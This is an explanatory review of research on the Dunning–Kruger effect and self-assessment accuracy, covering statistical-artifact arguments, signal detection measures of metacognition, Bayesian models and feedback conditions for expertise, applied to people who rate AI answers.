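Someone at the 5th percentile can overestimate their rank by up to 95 points but underestimate it by only 5. So even if people made random errors of the same size at every level of skill, those at the bottom would tend to overestimate their rank and those at the top would tend to underestimate it.

Magnus and Peresetsky argue that this explains the whole Dunning–Kruger effect, which they call a statistical artifact. They studied 665 students in Moscow who took a two-part statistics exam. After the first part, each student predicted their total grade out of 100, and earned a bonus point if the prediction was within three points. The average grade was 39.8 and the average prediction was 38.6, so the students were not overconfident on average. In the model, each prediction is the student's true grade plus random noise. If the sum falls below 0 or above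 100, the model replaces it with a number inside the scale. They report that the model fits the data almost perfectly.

The fit is less impressive than it sounds because it required more than twice the noise estimated from the individual predictions. That estimate had a standard deviation of about 12.7 points, close to the actual spread of 13.0 in the differences between prediction and grade. To match the curve of average predictions almost perfectly, they had to set it at 29.6. Larger errors make the ends of the scale affect the average much more. With a plain floor at zero, a student who scores 10 would predict about 11.5 on average if the noise were 12.7 points, but about 17.5 if it were 29.6.

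The model also assumes that each student's prediction would centre on the true grade if the scale had no ends. Under this assumption, the floor and ceiling produce the whole pattern. If predictions instead rose less steeply than true grades, the floor and ceiling would account for less of it. These limits probably affect the predictions of students with very high or low grades, but they are unlikely to explain why a student near the middle of the scale misjudges her grade.

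### Looking for a difference that regression would not produce

If regression gives everyone the same slope, the obvious test is to check whether the slope is the same. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) did this with 929 people, who took an intelligence test and rated their own intelligence. They used two statistical tests, and *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (Hiller, 2023) reports the results of both.

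The Glejser test fits a line that predicts self-ratings from intelligence scores, measures how far each self-rating is from the line, and checks whether those distances are larger at one end. If people of low ability were guessing more wildly, their ratings would be more scattered around the line, but the correlation between ability and scatter was only −0.05.

The other test checked whether the relationship between measured intelligence and self-rated intelligence is curved. If people need ability to judge ability, self-ratings should hardly rise with intelligence among the least able and rise more steeply among the most able. Gignac and Zajenkowski found a straight-line relationship and concluded that the Dunning-Kruger effect was mostly a statistical artifact.

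The Glejser test detects differences in how consistent people's self-ratings are, but the dual-burden account is also about how far those ratings are from the truth. If every person of low ability overrated themselves by exactly 40 points, they would all be badly wrong, but the test could miss this because their errors would not vary. Hiller notes that Gignac himself later questioned whether the test was valid for this purpose.

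Hiller's main objection is to how Gignac and Zajenkowski converted people's self-ratings into IQ scores. Participants marked one of 25 boxes to show how intelligent they were compared with other people, and the boxes became scores from 40 to 160, in steps of five. Box 20 became an IQ of 135, which only about one person in a hundred exceeds. Hiller thinks someone who marked that box more likely meant "better than about 80 percent of people", which is an IQ of about 112. Box 10 became an IQ of 85, around the 16th percentile, when the person probably meant something like the 40th percentile, or an IQ of 96.

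Hiller argues that the conversion hid overestimation among people of low ability and exaggerated it among people of high ability. He notes that the most able participants appeared to overestimate themselves, which is unusual in this research. But he did not reanalyse the data, and he admits that he is guessing what people meant by the boxes. His examples also compare self-ratings with true IQ, while the Glejser test uses distances from the fitted line. Numbering the boxes 1 to 25, without converting them to IQ, would have given the same correlation. The correlation could change if people did not think of the steps between boxes as equal, but only a reanalysis could show by how much.

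In *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025) applied Gignac and Zajenkowski's models to a nationally representative British birth cohort and did find the Dunning–Kruger effect. They combined 18 tests that the children took at ages 5, 10 and 16, which should remove much of the luck in any single score. They then compared the combined scores with the children's ratings of their own school performance and cleverness. Males tended to overrate themselves relative to females, but the effect did not differ by gender.

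This is better evidence of a real difference than the 1999 charts, because a common slope would not produce it. But ratings of cleverness have no natural unit either, so a bend in the line may come from how people use the rating scale. At most, these studies support the claim that if the least able do have less insight into their own ability, the difference is hard to detect after correcting for regression to the mean, and may depend on the measure.

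### Money, accountability and a failed resuscitation test

The logic training in 1999 had suggested that weak students were not just hiding what they knew. Ehrlinger and colleagues tested this further by giving people reasons to be accurate. They gave 46 people at a shooting competition a test of gun safety and knowledge, and promised some $10 if their average confidence came within 5 percentage points of their score. The money didn't make them more accurate, and if anything, the poor scorers became more overconfident.

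In a second experiment, 57 students took a logic test. The experimenter showed some of them a small pile of hundred-dollar bills and offered $100 to anyone who could state exactly how many of the 20 questions they had answered correctly, with a smaller prize for coming close. Nobody won the $100, and two students won the smaller prize. In a third experiment, 42 students took a similar test, and those who expected a professor to interview them about their answers gave slightly higher estimates of their scores than the others.

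These samples are small, but they give little support to the idea that weak performers are hiding what they know. The results are consistent with regression to the mean, an explanation in which people lack the information and so can't provide it even when paid. For the same reason, a developer who offers raters a bonus for honest self-assessment may not get more accurate answers.

Ehrlinger and colleagues also asked whether people with low scores misjudged their own performance or everyone else's. They combined three of the 1999 studies with their own exam study and worked out how much weight students gave to their estimates of their own score and of the average score when guessing their rank. Then they replaced one estimate at a time with the true figure. With their own true scores, the bottom quarter would have placed themselves at the 28th percentile instead of the 58th. They would have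 moved further from the truth, to the 63rd, if given the true average score instead.

The bottom quarter mainly misjudged their own answers. They thought 66 percent were right, but only 33 percent were. The better-than-average effect therefore explains less of the error, since it concerns comparisons with others. But guesses about raw scores also regress toward the mean, and the average student got 61 percent right. The calculation doesn't show why people made the error.

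Dunning's best example doesn't use percentiles. In a class of 95 medical students learning CPR, 36 failed the test. Only three of the 36 realized this before they saw a video of their performance, and only 17 realized it afterwards.

The fact that only three of the failing students thought they had failed is weaker evidence of poor insight than it looks. Dunning doesn't report how many of the 59 students who passed thought they had failed. If that was also about one in twelve, the students' opinions were unrelated to their results, and those who failed had no less insight than those who passed. Regression is a less likely explanation for the nineteen students who watched themselves fail on video and still didn't recognize it. They had seen all the evidence, but they probably didn't know what good resuscitation looks like.

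### Choosing people by what they say about themselves

Dunning points out that overestimation can have consequences whatever causes it. He gives the example of more than 1,100 medical students taking a course on obstetrics and gynaecology. Those who got a D+ or worse on the final exam had expected a B− on average. The statistician Andrew Gelman agrees in *Can the “Dunning-Kruger effect” be explained as a misunderstanding of regression to the mean?* (2021), writing that even if regression accounts for the entire pattern, people with low ability still overestimate how well they will do.

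Gelman adds that anyone evaluating predictions should group people by what they predicted and then look at how they performed. This order is also practical for a developer, who knows what applicants claim about themselves but not yet how good they are.

Suppose a developer asks applicants where they rank and hires the quarter who rank themselves highest. If estimated and actual rank correlate at .19, as in the 1999 grammar study, and both follow a bell curve, the people hired will average about the 57th percentile of actual skill, and about 18 percent of them will come from the weakest quarter of applicants. Random hiring would give the 50th percentile and 25 percent. If Adamecz and colleagues' finding carries over, the method will also favour men over equally able women.

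Asking people how many questions they got right on a test they have just taken may work better. The grammar study's correlation of .54 for scores would raise the average to about the 70th percentile. But a developer who has given applicants a test can look at their scores instead.

The better-than-average effect does no harm in this example. If everyone rates themselves 11 points too high, the order stays the same, and the developer can subtract 11. Reluctance to give extreme answers is also harmless, because the developer can correct it by stretching the scale. The harm comes from the weak correlation, because adjusting the self-ratings can't add information they don't contain.

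## Whether low skill hides a person's own errors

The dual-burden account is about whether people suspect the answers they get wrong. One estimate for a whole test can't show this, and a person's confidence in each answer comes closer. The two measures can differ a great deal, as McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*. They describe a study in which 2,043 hospital visitors took a quiz about Covid-19. The bottom quarter got about 35 percent right and the top quarter about 55 percent, but people at every level rated their own knowledge at close to 7 out of 10. The visitors also rated their certainty about each answer, and here the weakest were considerably less certain than the strongest, even though their overall ratings would usually be taken to mean that they had no idea how little they knew.

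### Separating confidence from insight

Psychologists analyse confidence ratings with signal detection theory, which assumes that a person choosing between two answers relies on noisy evidence. Her impression of the evidence falls somewhere on a line, with support for answer A to the right of the middle and support for answer B to the left. Her impressions cluster on the right when A is correct and on the left when B is correct, but the clusters overlap. She picks the answer whose side her impression falls on, and she is more confident the further it falls from the middle, because an impression far to one side is rarely wrong.

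The distance between the clusters, in standard deviations, measures how well she can tell the answers apart:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is how often she picks A when A is correct, F is how often she picks A when B is correct, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. If H is 70 percent and F is 30 percent, d′ is 1.05.

Suppose Ines and Paul each judge 100 pairs of equal difficulty. Both get 70 right, and both say they are sure of 60 of their choices.

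| | Ines | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Sure, and right | 47 | 42 |
| Sure, and wrong | 13 | 18 |
| Unsure, and right | 23 | 28 |
| Unsure, and wrong | 17 | 12 |
| Accuracy when sure | 78% | 70% |
| Accuracy when unsure | 58% | 70% |

If someone asked them afterwards how many they got right, both might say 70 and seem to have perfect insight. But Paul is as likely to be sure of a wrong answer as of a right one, so his confidence doesn't help anyone tell which of his answers to trust.

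Ines's confidence is about as informative as it could be for someone with a d′ of 1.05. To quantify this, researchers calculate the d′ that a person with perfect insight would need to produce the same confidence ratings. The result, called meta-d′, measures metacognitive sensitivity and is about 1.05 for Ines and 0 for Paul. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives metacognitive efficiency, which is about 1 for Ines and 0 for Paul.

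Researchers separately measure a person's general tendency to be confident, which they call metacognitive bias. They average her confidence in her right answers, average her confidence in her wrong answers, and take the midpoint. A plain average over all answers would mix confidence with skill. If two people both rate their confidence at 3 when they are right and 2 when they are wrong, the one who is right 90 percent of the time averages 2.9 and the one who is right 60 percent of the time averages 2.6, but both have a metacognitive bias of 2.5.

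Fleming and Lau use these measures to distinguish two readings of the dual-burden account. On the weaker reading, low performers have less sensitivity only because they have less information, which would be expected. On the stronger reading, which Fleming and Lau attribute to Dunning and Kruger, doing a task and judging one's performance draw on the same resources, so low performers would also make poorer use of the information they have, and their efficiency would be lower too.

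### The rational model

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, imagine a person who reasons well from poor information. She begins a test with some belief about her ability. After each question she has a sense of whether she got it right, and this sense is sometimes mistaken. She then combines her prior belief with these signals by Bayes' rule, the formula for how far evidence should change a belief. For each question the model has two steps:

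p = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

P(she thinks she was right) = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

Here θ is her ability as she sees it, β is the difficulty of the question, and g is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.2 with five options. Together they determine p, the chance that someone of that ability gets the question right. The error rate ε is the chance that she is mistaken about whether her answer was right. It is 0 if she always knows and 0.5 if her judgment is no better than chance.

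In the first variant, ε is the same for everyone. Jansen and colleagues began by setting it to 0, so their simulated people always knew which of their answers were right. The lowest scorers still overestimated themselves and the highest scorers slightly underestimated themselves, because their prior belief pulled their estimates towards the middle. This setup is a little artificial, since anyone who knew which answers were right could just count them. The model instead calculates how able the person would think she was, and then the score someone of that ability should expect on questions of average difficulty.

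A more optimistic prior raises everyone's estimate, which makes low scorers' errors the larger ones, as the better-than-average effect does. Raising ε, the rate at which people misjudge their own answers, brings estimates closer together. A person with 4 right answers out of 20 who misjudges 40 percent of her answers will feel right about 2.4 of the 4 and about 6.4 of the 16 she got wrong, 8.8 in total. Someone with 16 right answers and the same error rate will feel right about 11.2. Their scores differ by 12 questions, but the number they feel right about differs by only 2.4. With signals this poor, both people have good reason to fall back on what they expected beforehand.

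The second variant lets the error rate fall as the score rises:

ε = ε₀ − α × (share of answers right)

This expresses the dual-burden account mathematically. If α is 0, everyone has the same error rate and the second variant is the same as the first. If α is positive, low scorers are worse at noticing their errors, and the line relating estimates to scores bends.

The two variants differ most for people with very high or very low scores, who are rare. Dividing people into quarters hides the difference because it leaves only four points to compare. Jansen and colleagues therefore planned for 4,000 people in each of two studies. In simulations based on smaller pilots, samples of this size had favored the second variant more than 80 percent of the time. The researchers recruited people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them the closest versions they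 could get of the 1999 grammar or logic questions. They removed people who twice failed questions about the instructions or finished in under five minutes, which should have excluded many who clicked at random.

| | Grammar | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 3,515 | 3,543 |
| Average score out of 20 | 10.17 | 9.45 |
| Average estimate | 12.49 | 10.86 |
| Best-fitting ε, same for everyone | 0.40 | 0.45 |
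| Best-fitting ε, falling from a score of 0 to a score of 20 | 0.45 to 0.35 | 0.50 to 0.35 |
| Typical distance between prediction and estimate, first variant | 3.76 | 3.97 |
| Typical distance, second variant | 3.74 | 3.94 |

The second variant fitted better in both studies. A likelihood ratio test, which checks whether an extra parameter improves the fit by more than chance would, gave 36.95 for grammar and 56.91 for logic, where anything above 3.84 counts as significant. So the line very probably bends, but only slightly. Letting ε vary improved predictions of a person's estimate by two or three hundredths of a question (last two rows, calculated from the total squared errors that Jansen and colleagues report). In the fitted model, even someone with a perfect score would misjudge 35 percent of her answers, so most of the poor insight is common to everyone. An earlier conference version,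 *Modeling the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, found "only weak support" for a link between performance and metacognitive ability.

The evidence for ε is also indirect. Participants in these studies did not report their confidence in single answers, so Jansen and colleagues inferred the error rate from how estimated totals rose with actual scores. Other factors could affect that relationship. For example, both variants of the model give everyone the same prior, so if people who are bad at grammar start with different expectations from people who are good at it, that difference could be mistaken for a difference in ε. The participants predicted their scores before the test, but Jansen and colleagues analysed only the estimates they gave afterwards.

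### The registered report

*Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) measured people's confidence in each answer they gave. It was a registered report, meaning that a journal accepted the study's plan before the researchers collected the data. The final sample was 151 current or former university students, most of them at Edinburgh. Each puzzle showed a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing, and participants chose which of two shapes completed it. The grid disappeared after 17 seconds.

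McIntosh and colleagues measured participants' skill with 48 puzzles. Participants then solved 90 more and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 ("very uncertain") to 4 ("very certain"). Afterwards, they estimated their rank among 100 Edinburgh students and their score on a scale where 0 meant guessing and 100 meant perfect. Measuring skill on separate puzzles avoided using the same answers to assess both skill and self-judgment.

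The Dunning–Kruger effect appeared. Skill correlated with overestimation at −0.57 for rank and −0.43 for score, so less skilled people overrated themselves more. The confidence ratings gave a different picture. These are their correlations with performance on the main test, measured by d′:

| | Correlation | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Metacognitive efficiency | −0.13 | −0.29 to 0.05 |
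| Metacognitive bias | 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.45 |

Poor performers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but they used the information they had about as well as anyone else. They were less confident than good performers. Everyone gave their wrong answers similarly low confidence ratings. Good performers rated their right answers much higher, while poor performers rated theirs only slightly higher than the best performers rated their wrong ones.

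Efficiency has d′ as its denominator, so errors in measuring d′ lower the correlation between the two. McIntosh and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which could have hidden a small positive relation. A large one is unlikely, though. Efficiency's correlation with skill on the separate set of puzzles is less affected by the problem, and it was −0.12.

The ratings show that poor performers were less confident than good ones, but they can't show whether the poor performers were still overconfident. The worst of them were close to guessing, yet their average rating was about 2.3, near the middle of the scale. McIntosh and colleagues argue that this was appropriate because the best performers also averaged about 2.3 on the puzzles they got wrong. But the best performers may have been overconfident about those puzzles too. Fleming and Lau note that a rating of 4 means little outside an experiment,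 whereas a stated probability of 70 percent can be compared with how often the person is right.

McIntosh and colleagues then used path analysis to investigate what caused the overestimation. This method divides a correlation among the routes by which one variable might affect another. Low skill could lead to overestimation through a low score, or through poor sensitivity, poor efficiency or a tendency towards confidence. Routes with negative values strengthen the Dunning–Kruger effect, and those with positive values weaken it.

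- For rank, the route through the score came to −0.69 and the three metacognitive routes together to +0.15.
- For the estimated score, the planned model gave −0.17 and −0.12, and neither was clearly different from zero. After the team dropped the weakest routes, as their plan allowed, the figures were −0.45 for the score and +0.15 for sensitivity.

They concluded that poor insight does not drive the effect and, if anything, slightly counteracts it. The evidence is clearer for estimated rank than for estimated score, where the result depended on which paths stayed in the model. The path through the score was bound to be strong, because regression to the mean turns low scores into overestimates. Path analysis does not explain why the estimates follow performance so weakly. It could have shown that poor insight added to the problem, but it did not.

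In a further, unplanned comparison, McIntosh and colleagues found that a model with no metacognitive measures was better by an "astronomically large" margin. That margin is probably meaningless. They compared the models by AIC, a score for which lower is better, and removing each metacognitive measure lowered the score by about 1,300 or 1,400 points. A model with fewer measurements to explain gets a lower score for that reason alone, so AIC can fairly compare only models of the same measurements.

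McIntosh and colleagues say that their results "refute the dual-burden account". They grant that unskilled people lack insight in the sense of being less able to tell which answers are right, but they reject the idea that this makes people overestimate themselves, or that unskilled people are worse at self-monitoring as such. They found much the same in a 2019 study with much simpler tasks, pointing at a dot and remembering where it had been. They also allow for exceptions when a person consistently follows a wrong rule, like the eight students in 1999 who failed every card problem and thought they had solved most of them.

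### Confidence in single answers elsewhere

In a 2026 study, McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They gave 537 British adults 30 true-or-false statements about viruses, vaccines and probability, and asked them to rate their confidence after each. People who knew less were less confident, with a correlation of 0.26 between knowledge and metacognitive bias. Unlike the worst scorers, the best scorers were clearly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The test did not meet the assumptions needed to calculate meta-d′, so we can't tell from the study whether the worst scorers had lower metacognitive efficiency or just knew less.

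Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien (2026) came to a different conclusion in a conference abstract. They gave 383 undergraduates a 20-question English test and asked them to judge the accuracy of each answer. Low performers were highly confident in right and wrong answers alike, which they present as support for the dual-burden account. The abstract gives no figures for confidence, so it is unclear whether low performers differed from high performers, or by how much. In both studies, low performers were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, but that confidence was low among the British adults and high among the undergraduates.

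*Unskilled and unaware* (2024) reports a study in which 653 students estimated their scores and rated how sure they were of those estimates. Low performers were less sure than high performers, which suggests some awareness that they might be wrong. But among low performers, those with the least accurate estimates were the most sure of them, while among high performers, those with the most accurate estimates were the most sure. This may be because people who think they did well are generally surer of their estimates. Since low performers mostly err by guessing too high and high performers by guessing too low, higher guesses would tend to be less accurate in the first group and more accurate in the second.

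People with low skill aren't always poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* (2023) tested clinicians on claims about vaccine efficacy and p values, a common statistic in medical research. Those who judged fewer than 4 of 12 claims correctly were noticeably less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. The better performers were very confident in both, so their confidence was less useful for finding their mistakes.

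### Why the studies seem to disagree

The two main studies seem to reach opposite conclusions in large part because they mean different things by insight. Jansen and colleagues concluded that low performers are less able to tell whether an answer is right, and McIntosh and colleagues found the same weakness when they measured it directly. The model's error rate ε is closest to a measure of sensitivity, and it does not distinguish between a person who misjudges her answers because she knows too little and one who does so because she monitors herself badly. The registered report separated these two causes and found evidence only for the first.

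The two studies still differ on whether poor error detection contributes to overestimation. Jansen and colleagues found that it does, but the effect was so small that they needed thousands of people to detect it. A study of 151 people could easily miss an effect that small, though it would be unlikely to miss one large enough to explain why people near the bottom rank themselves above average. The two results are therefore compatible if poor error detection adds a little to a pattern that comes mostly from optimistic and uncertain estimates.

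The tasks may explain why low performers were unconfident in some studies and confident in others. A weak performer may know they are stuck on a grid of shapes, but apply a mistaken grammar rule as confidently as those eight students applied their rule to the cards. *Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2021) reports that intuitive errors predict overconfidence on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each suggest an obvious but wrong answer. This explanation is still a guess, because the studies also differ in their participants and confidence scales.

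### What a weak rater's confidence is worth

A developer who wants to discard bad labels has little reason to care whether a rater lacks knowledge or monitors herself badly. Her sensitivity determines how many errors her confidence can reveal, and signal detection theory gives an upper limit on that sensitivity. The table shows the result of keeping only the half of a rater's choices that she is most confident in, assuming perfect metacognitive efficiency and equally hard pairs.

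| Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy on the surer half |
|---|---|
| 60% | 66% |
| 75% | 87% |
| 90% | 99% |

Filtering by confidence removes nearly all of the strongest rater's errors, but about a third of the weakest rater's remaining labels are still wrong after the developer has discarded half of them. Real batches mix easy and hard pairs, and a rater who recognizes the easy ones can do better. A rater with lower efficiency will do worse, and the filter does not improve the labels of a rater like Paul.

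A rater's average confidence might still be a clue to her skill, since poor performers were less confident overall in both of the Edinburgh team's studies. But correlations of about 0.3 are too weak to identify poor raters reliably, and they don't help find the bad labels within one rater's work.

A rater who is wrong can even be more confident than one who is right. A developer who keeps only the most confident labels will then keep the mistakes of the rater with a false belief about non-prescription medicines and discard the correct labels of a more careful rater who hesitated.

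## When people judge their own performance well

People's opinions of their own abilities are somewhat related to how well they perform. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses of how self-ratings correlate with performance, covering abilities including schoolwork, sport and medicine. The average correlation was .29. According to Iowa State University (2014), the meta-analyses included more than 330,000 people, though some may have been counted more than once.

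With a correlation of .29, if you picked two people at random, the one with the higher opinion of her own performance would be the better performer about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a guess. This figure comes from the formula used earlier for the students who graded grammar tests.

The correlation was much higher for skill in a foreign language, at .63, enough to win the bet 72 percent of the time. It was lowest for nonverbal skills such as reading other people's faces, at .09, enough to win it 53 percent of the time. The other twenty results were between .15 and .39.

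Zell and Krizan also compared different kinds of task and question:

| Comparison | Correlations | Meta-analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of a specific skill / of general ability | .28 / .18 | 7 |
| Objective scoring / someone's opinion of the performance | .30 / .22 | 4 / 4 |
| Familiar task / unfamiliar task | .32 / .26 | 2 |
| Simple task / complex task | .32 / .20 | 2 |
| Self-rating after the task / before it | .29 / .27 | 4 |

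They did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. The first difference is among the more convincing, because the same seven meta-analyses supplied both numbers. It also makes sense that people know more about how well they shoot free throws than about how athletic they are, since they can define "athletic" to suit themselves. The advantage of objective scoring is doubtful. One of the four meta-analyses behind the .30 is the one on foreign languages, and the other three average about .19, which is lower than the figure for subjective scoring.

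The last row is surprising because taking a test ought to show people how good they are at it. Zell and Krizan suggest that people with a low opinion of themselves find a task harder than equally successful people with a high opinion of themselves. Their experience of the test then confirms what they already believed.

A correlation also can't show whether people overrate or underrate themselves, which depends a good deal on how hard the task is.

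### Hard tasks and easy tasks

Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) tested how well people judge their own rank in *Skilled or Unskilled, but Still Unaware of It*, using twelve tasks across three studies. The best and worst performers were about equally accurate on moderately difficult tasks, but the best were less accurate than the worst on harder ones. They concluded that people at all skill levels make similar errors, and that a shared bias, which changes with difficulty, determines whose errors look larger. When a task feels hard, everyone tends to guess a lower rank, which makes weak performers more accurate and strong performers less accurate.

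Moore and Healy explain why difficulty would have this effect. In their theory, a person's score has two parts: how easy the test is for everyone (S), and her own skill or luck compared with other people (L). After the test she has an impression of her score, Y, which includes some error (E). If she expected a score of m beforehand, Bayes' rule gives these estimates:

her own score = m + (Y − m) × (vS + vL) / (vS + vL + vE)

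the average score = m + (Y − m) × vS / (vS + vL + vE)

Here vS, vL and vE are variances, which measure how much she thinks each part could vary. The first fraction is larger because her impression tells her something about her own skill or luck but nothing about anyone else's. (The formula for a person's own score in Moore and Healy's paper uses the second fraction. This seems to be a slip, because it contradicts their statement that someone who sees her score perfectly will estimate it perfectly.)

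Suppose three people take a test of twenty questions. Each expects to get 12 right, and the variances are 8 for S, 4 for L and 4 for E. Each then moves her estimate of her own score three-quarters of the way from 12 towards her impression of that score, and her estimate of the average score halfway from 12 towards the same impression. The table assumes that their impressions happen to be exactly right.

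| | Score | Estimate of own score | Estimate of average | Lead she believes she has | Actual lead | Error in lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy test, average 16** | | | | | | |
| Weak | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 | −4 | +4 |
| Average | 16 | 15 | 14 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Strong | 20 | 18 | 16 | +2 | +4 | −2 |
| **Hard test, average 8** | | | | | | |
| Weak | 4 | 6 | 8 | −2 | −4 | +2 |
| Average | 8 | 9 | 10 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
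| Strong | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 | +4 | −4 |

On the easy test, the weak person misjudges her standing more than the other two do, and on the hard test the strong person does. Yet all three have equally good information and use it in the same way. The strong person gets 12 right on the hard test, as she expected, and doesn't know that most people got only 8, so she concludes that the test is ordinary and that she is an ordinary performer.

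The students who took Moore and Healy's trivia quizzes made estimates much like these. Each extra question a student got right raised her estimate of her own score by 0.86 and of another student's by 0.31, after allowing for her expectations and the difficulty of the quiz. The students also had some idea of how reliable their estimates were. They gave a probability for every possible score, and those who spread their probabilities more widely tended to have larger errors, with a correlation of .54. A developer could therefore learn something about the reliability of raters' estimates by asking for a range as well as a best guess, even though such ranges are usually too narrow.

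### What feedback can teach

Moore and Healy's students got detailed feedback but did not clearly get better at judging their scores. After each of the eighteen quizzes they marked their own answers, then learned their score, another student's score and their percentile rank. On the hard quizzes they overestimated their scores by an average of 1.15 questions in the first three rounds and 0.63 in the last three, but the decline was too uneven to be statistically significant. Moore and Healy had expected little improvement, since people who already combine their expectations and impressions sensibly have little to correct. Each quiz also had new questions, and easy, medium and hard quizzes came in random order, so students' results on one quiz did little to help them judge the next.

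A weather forecaster is in a better position to learn from her predictions than a college admissions officer is. If she predicts rain for tomorrow, she finds out tomorrow whether she was right, and she will see similar conditions many times. The admissions officer may wait years to learn how a student turned out, and never learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, came to the subject from opposite sides. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied how experienced firefighters make good decisions quickly. They agreed that people develop skilled intuition only under two conditions:

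1. The situation contains reliable cues to the right answer.
2. The person has had enough opportunity to learn those cues.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though they couldn't at first explain how. Stock traders don't meet the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it. Firefighters don't meet the second when they face a kind of fire they have never seen.

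Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found real expertise among livestock judges, chess masters, test pilots and accountants, but poor performance by experienced clinical psychologists, personnel selectors, court judges and intelligence analysts. The two groups differed in several ways, including whether good feedback was available, how predictable the outcomes were and whether the thing being judged stayed the same, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise develops only under specific conditions.

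Shanteau put nurses, physicians and auditors on both of his lists, because they did some parts of their jobs well and others badly. Auditors may be good at checking unpaid bills but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters do better with temperature and rain than with hail, probably partly because hail is rarer, so they have fewer chances to learn. A person who is rightly confident in one part of her job may therefore be just as confident in a part where she has never learned to judge well.

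Zell and Krizan suggest that feedback helps explain their highest and lowest correlations. People who speak a foreign language get constant feedback, often from a listener's puzzled face, while people who think someone is lying rarely find out whether they were right. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one meta-analysis of each skill, and the two skills differ in other ways.

Frequent feedback can also make people worse at judging their own performance. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease himself and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

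Feedback may also fail to change how sure people feel. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain he knew how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as certain about the next candidate. Similarly, Simons's *Unskilled and optimistic* reports overconfident predictions by people who accurately judged their skill relative to others. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend asking whether the situation has reliable cues and whether the person has had a chance to learn them, rather than relying on how confident the person feels.

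### When people admit they know little about politics

Dolan (2025) reported in *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* that people who knew little about politics mostly admitted it. The original paper, *They Know What They Know and It Ain't Much* (Hall and Smith, 2025), covers 1,985 students in an introductory politics course over eleven semesters. The students took a 42-question test on American government and rated their own knowledge from 0 to 10. Their average test score was about 60 percent, and their self-ratings were modest.

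Hall and Smith had expected overconfidence and wanted to know whether taking the test would reduce it. About a third of the students chose to take the test before rating themselves, and the rest rated themselves first. The two groups gave similar ratings. Hall and Smith concluded that the students already knew how little they knew, so there was no overconfidence for the test to reduce.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. To measure overconfidence, Hall and Smith divided the students into fifths by test score and by self-rating, and subtracted one position from the other. If they ranked scores and self-ratings within the same group of students, the average difference will be close to zero whatever the students think of themselves. If every student had rated herself three points higher, the order and the result would be the same. Their second method, which measures how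 far each student is from the average, has the same problem.

The ratings are also hard to compare with the test scores. A rating of 10 meant that a student felt able to run a presidential campaign, so most people would choose a lower number. If a student rates herself a 4 and scores 60 percent on a civics test, she is not clearly overconfident or underconfident.

Hall and Smith suggest that earlier studies found overconfidence because they asked people how well they had done on a particular test. *Americans knowledge deficit and confidence surplus about politics* (Social Science Space, 2022) describes one such study, in which 1,209 people took a political quiz and then estimated their performance. About 70 percent were overconfident, and many of those who thought they had done best were among the worst. *People with the least political knowledge tend to be the most overconfident* (Dolan,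 2026) describes a study by Fulton and colleagues in which 216 people rated their confidence in each answer to a 60-question political test. The lowest scorers were again the most overconfident, but the largest group of participants was either underconfident or about right.

The form of the question probably matters, but general questions don't always make people modest. The hospital visitors who took the Covid-19 quiz rated their overall knowledge fairly highly, even when they knew little. Zell and Krizan also found that general self-ratings correlate less well with performance than specific ones. A general question may therefore make a group seem appropriately modest without showing which members know the most.

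A whole course may help people judge their own knowledge more than a single test does. In *Calibrating Confidence*, Jansa, Ringsmuth and Smith (2025) surveyed students before and after a semester-long course in American government. The students gained both knowledge and confidence, and the gap between the two shrank on average.

### The conditions raters work under

These studies tested students, professionals and members of the public on other tasks, so applying the findings to people who rate AI answers is an inference. Whether the inference holds depends on how hard the comparisons are, and on how often and how soon raters find out if they were right.

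Moore and Healy's theory predicts that if raters get mostly hard pairs because AI judges handle the rest, the raters will overestimate their own accuracy but believe that other raters are doing better. If a developer then tells raters to skip any pair that someone else would judge better, the strongest raters might skip pairs they should have kept, because they wouldn't realize that everyone else found those pairs just as hard.

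How much a rater can learn from experience depends on what she is judging. If she compares two short programs, she can run both and see within minutes which one works. With the two medicines, reliable cues exist and a pharmacist knows them, but the rater could judge hundreds of pairs without learning those cues unless someone tells her when she is wrong. (She could also look up the answer or ask an AI model, but then she would be judging how well she performs with that help.) If the two answers predict next year's share prices, there may be almost no reliable cues to learn, so even regular feedback would not make her a good judge.

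A correction straight after her choice would probably help most, because she would still remember picking the answer about the liver for its fluency and might trust fluency less next time. If she only gets an accuracy figure at the end of the month, she will know how often she was wrong but not what misled her. Kahneman's experience suggests that such a figure may not even make her less sure of her next choice.

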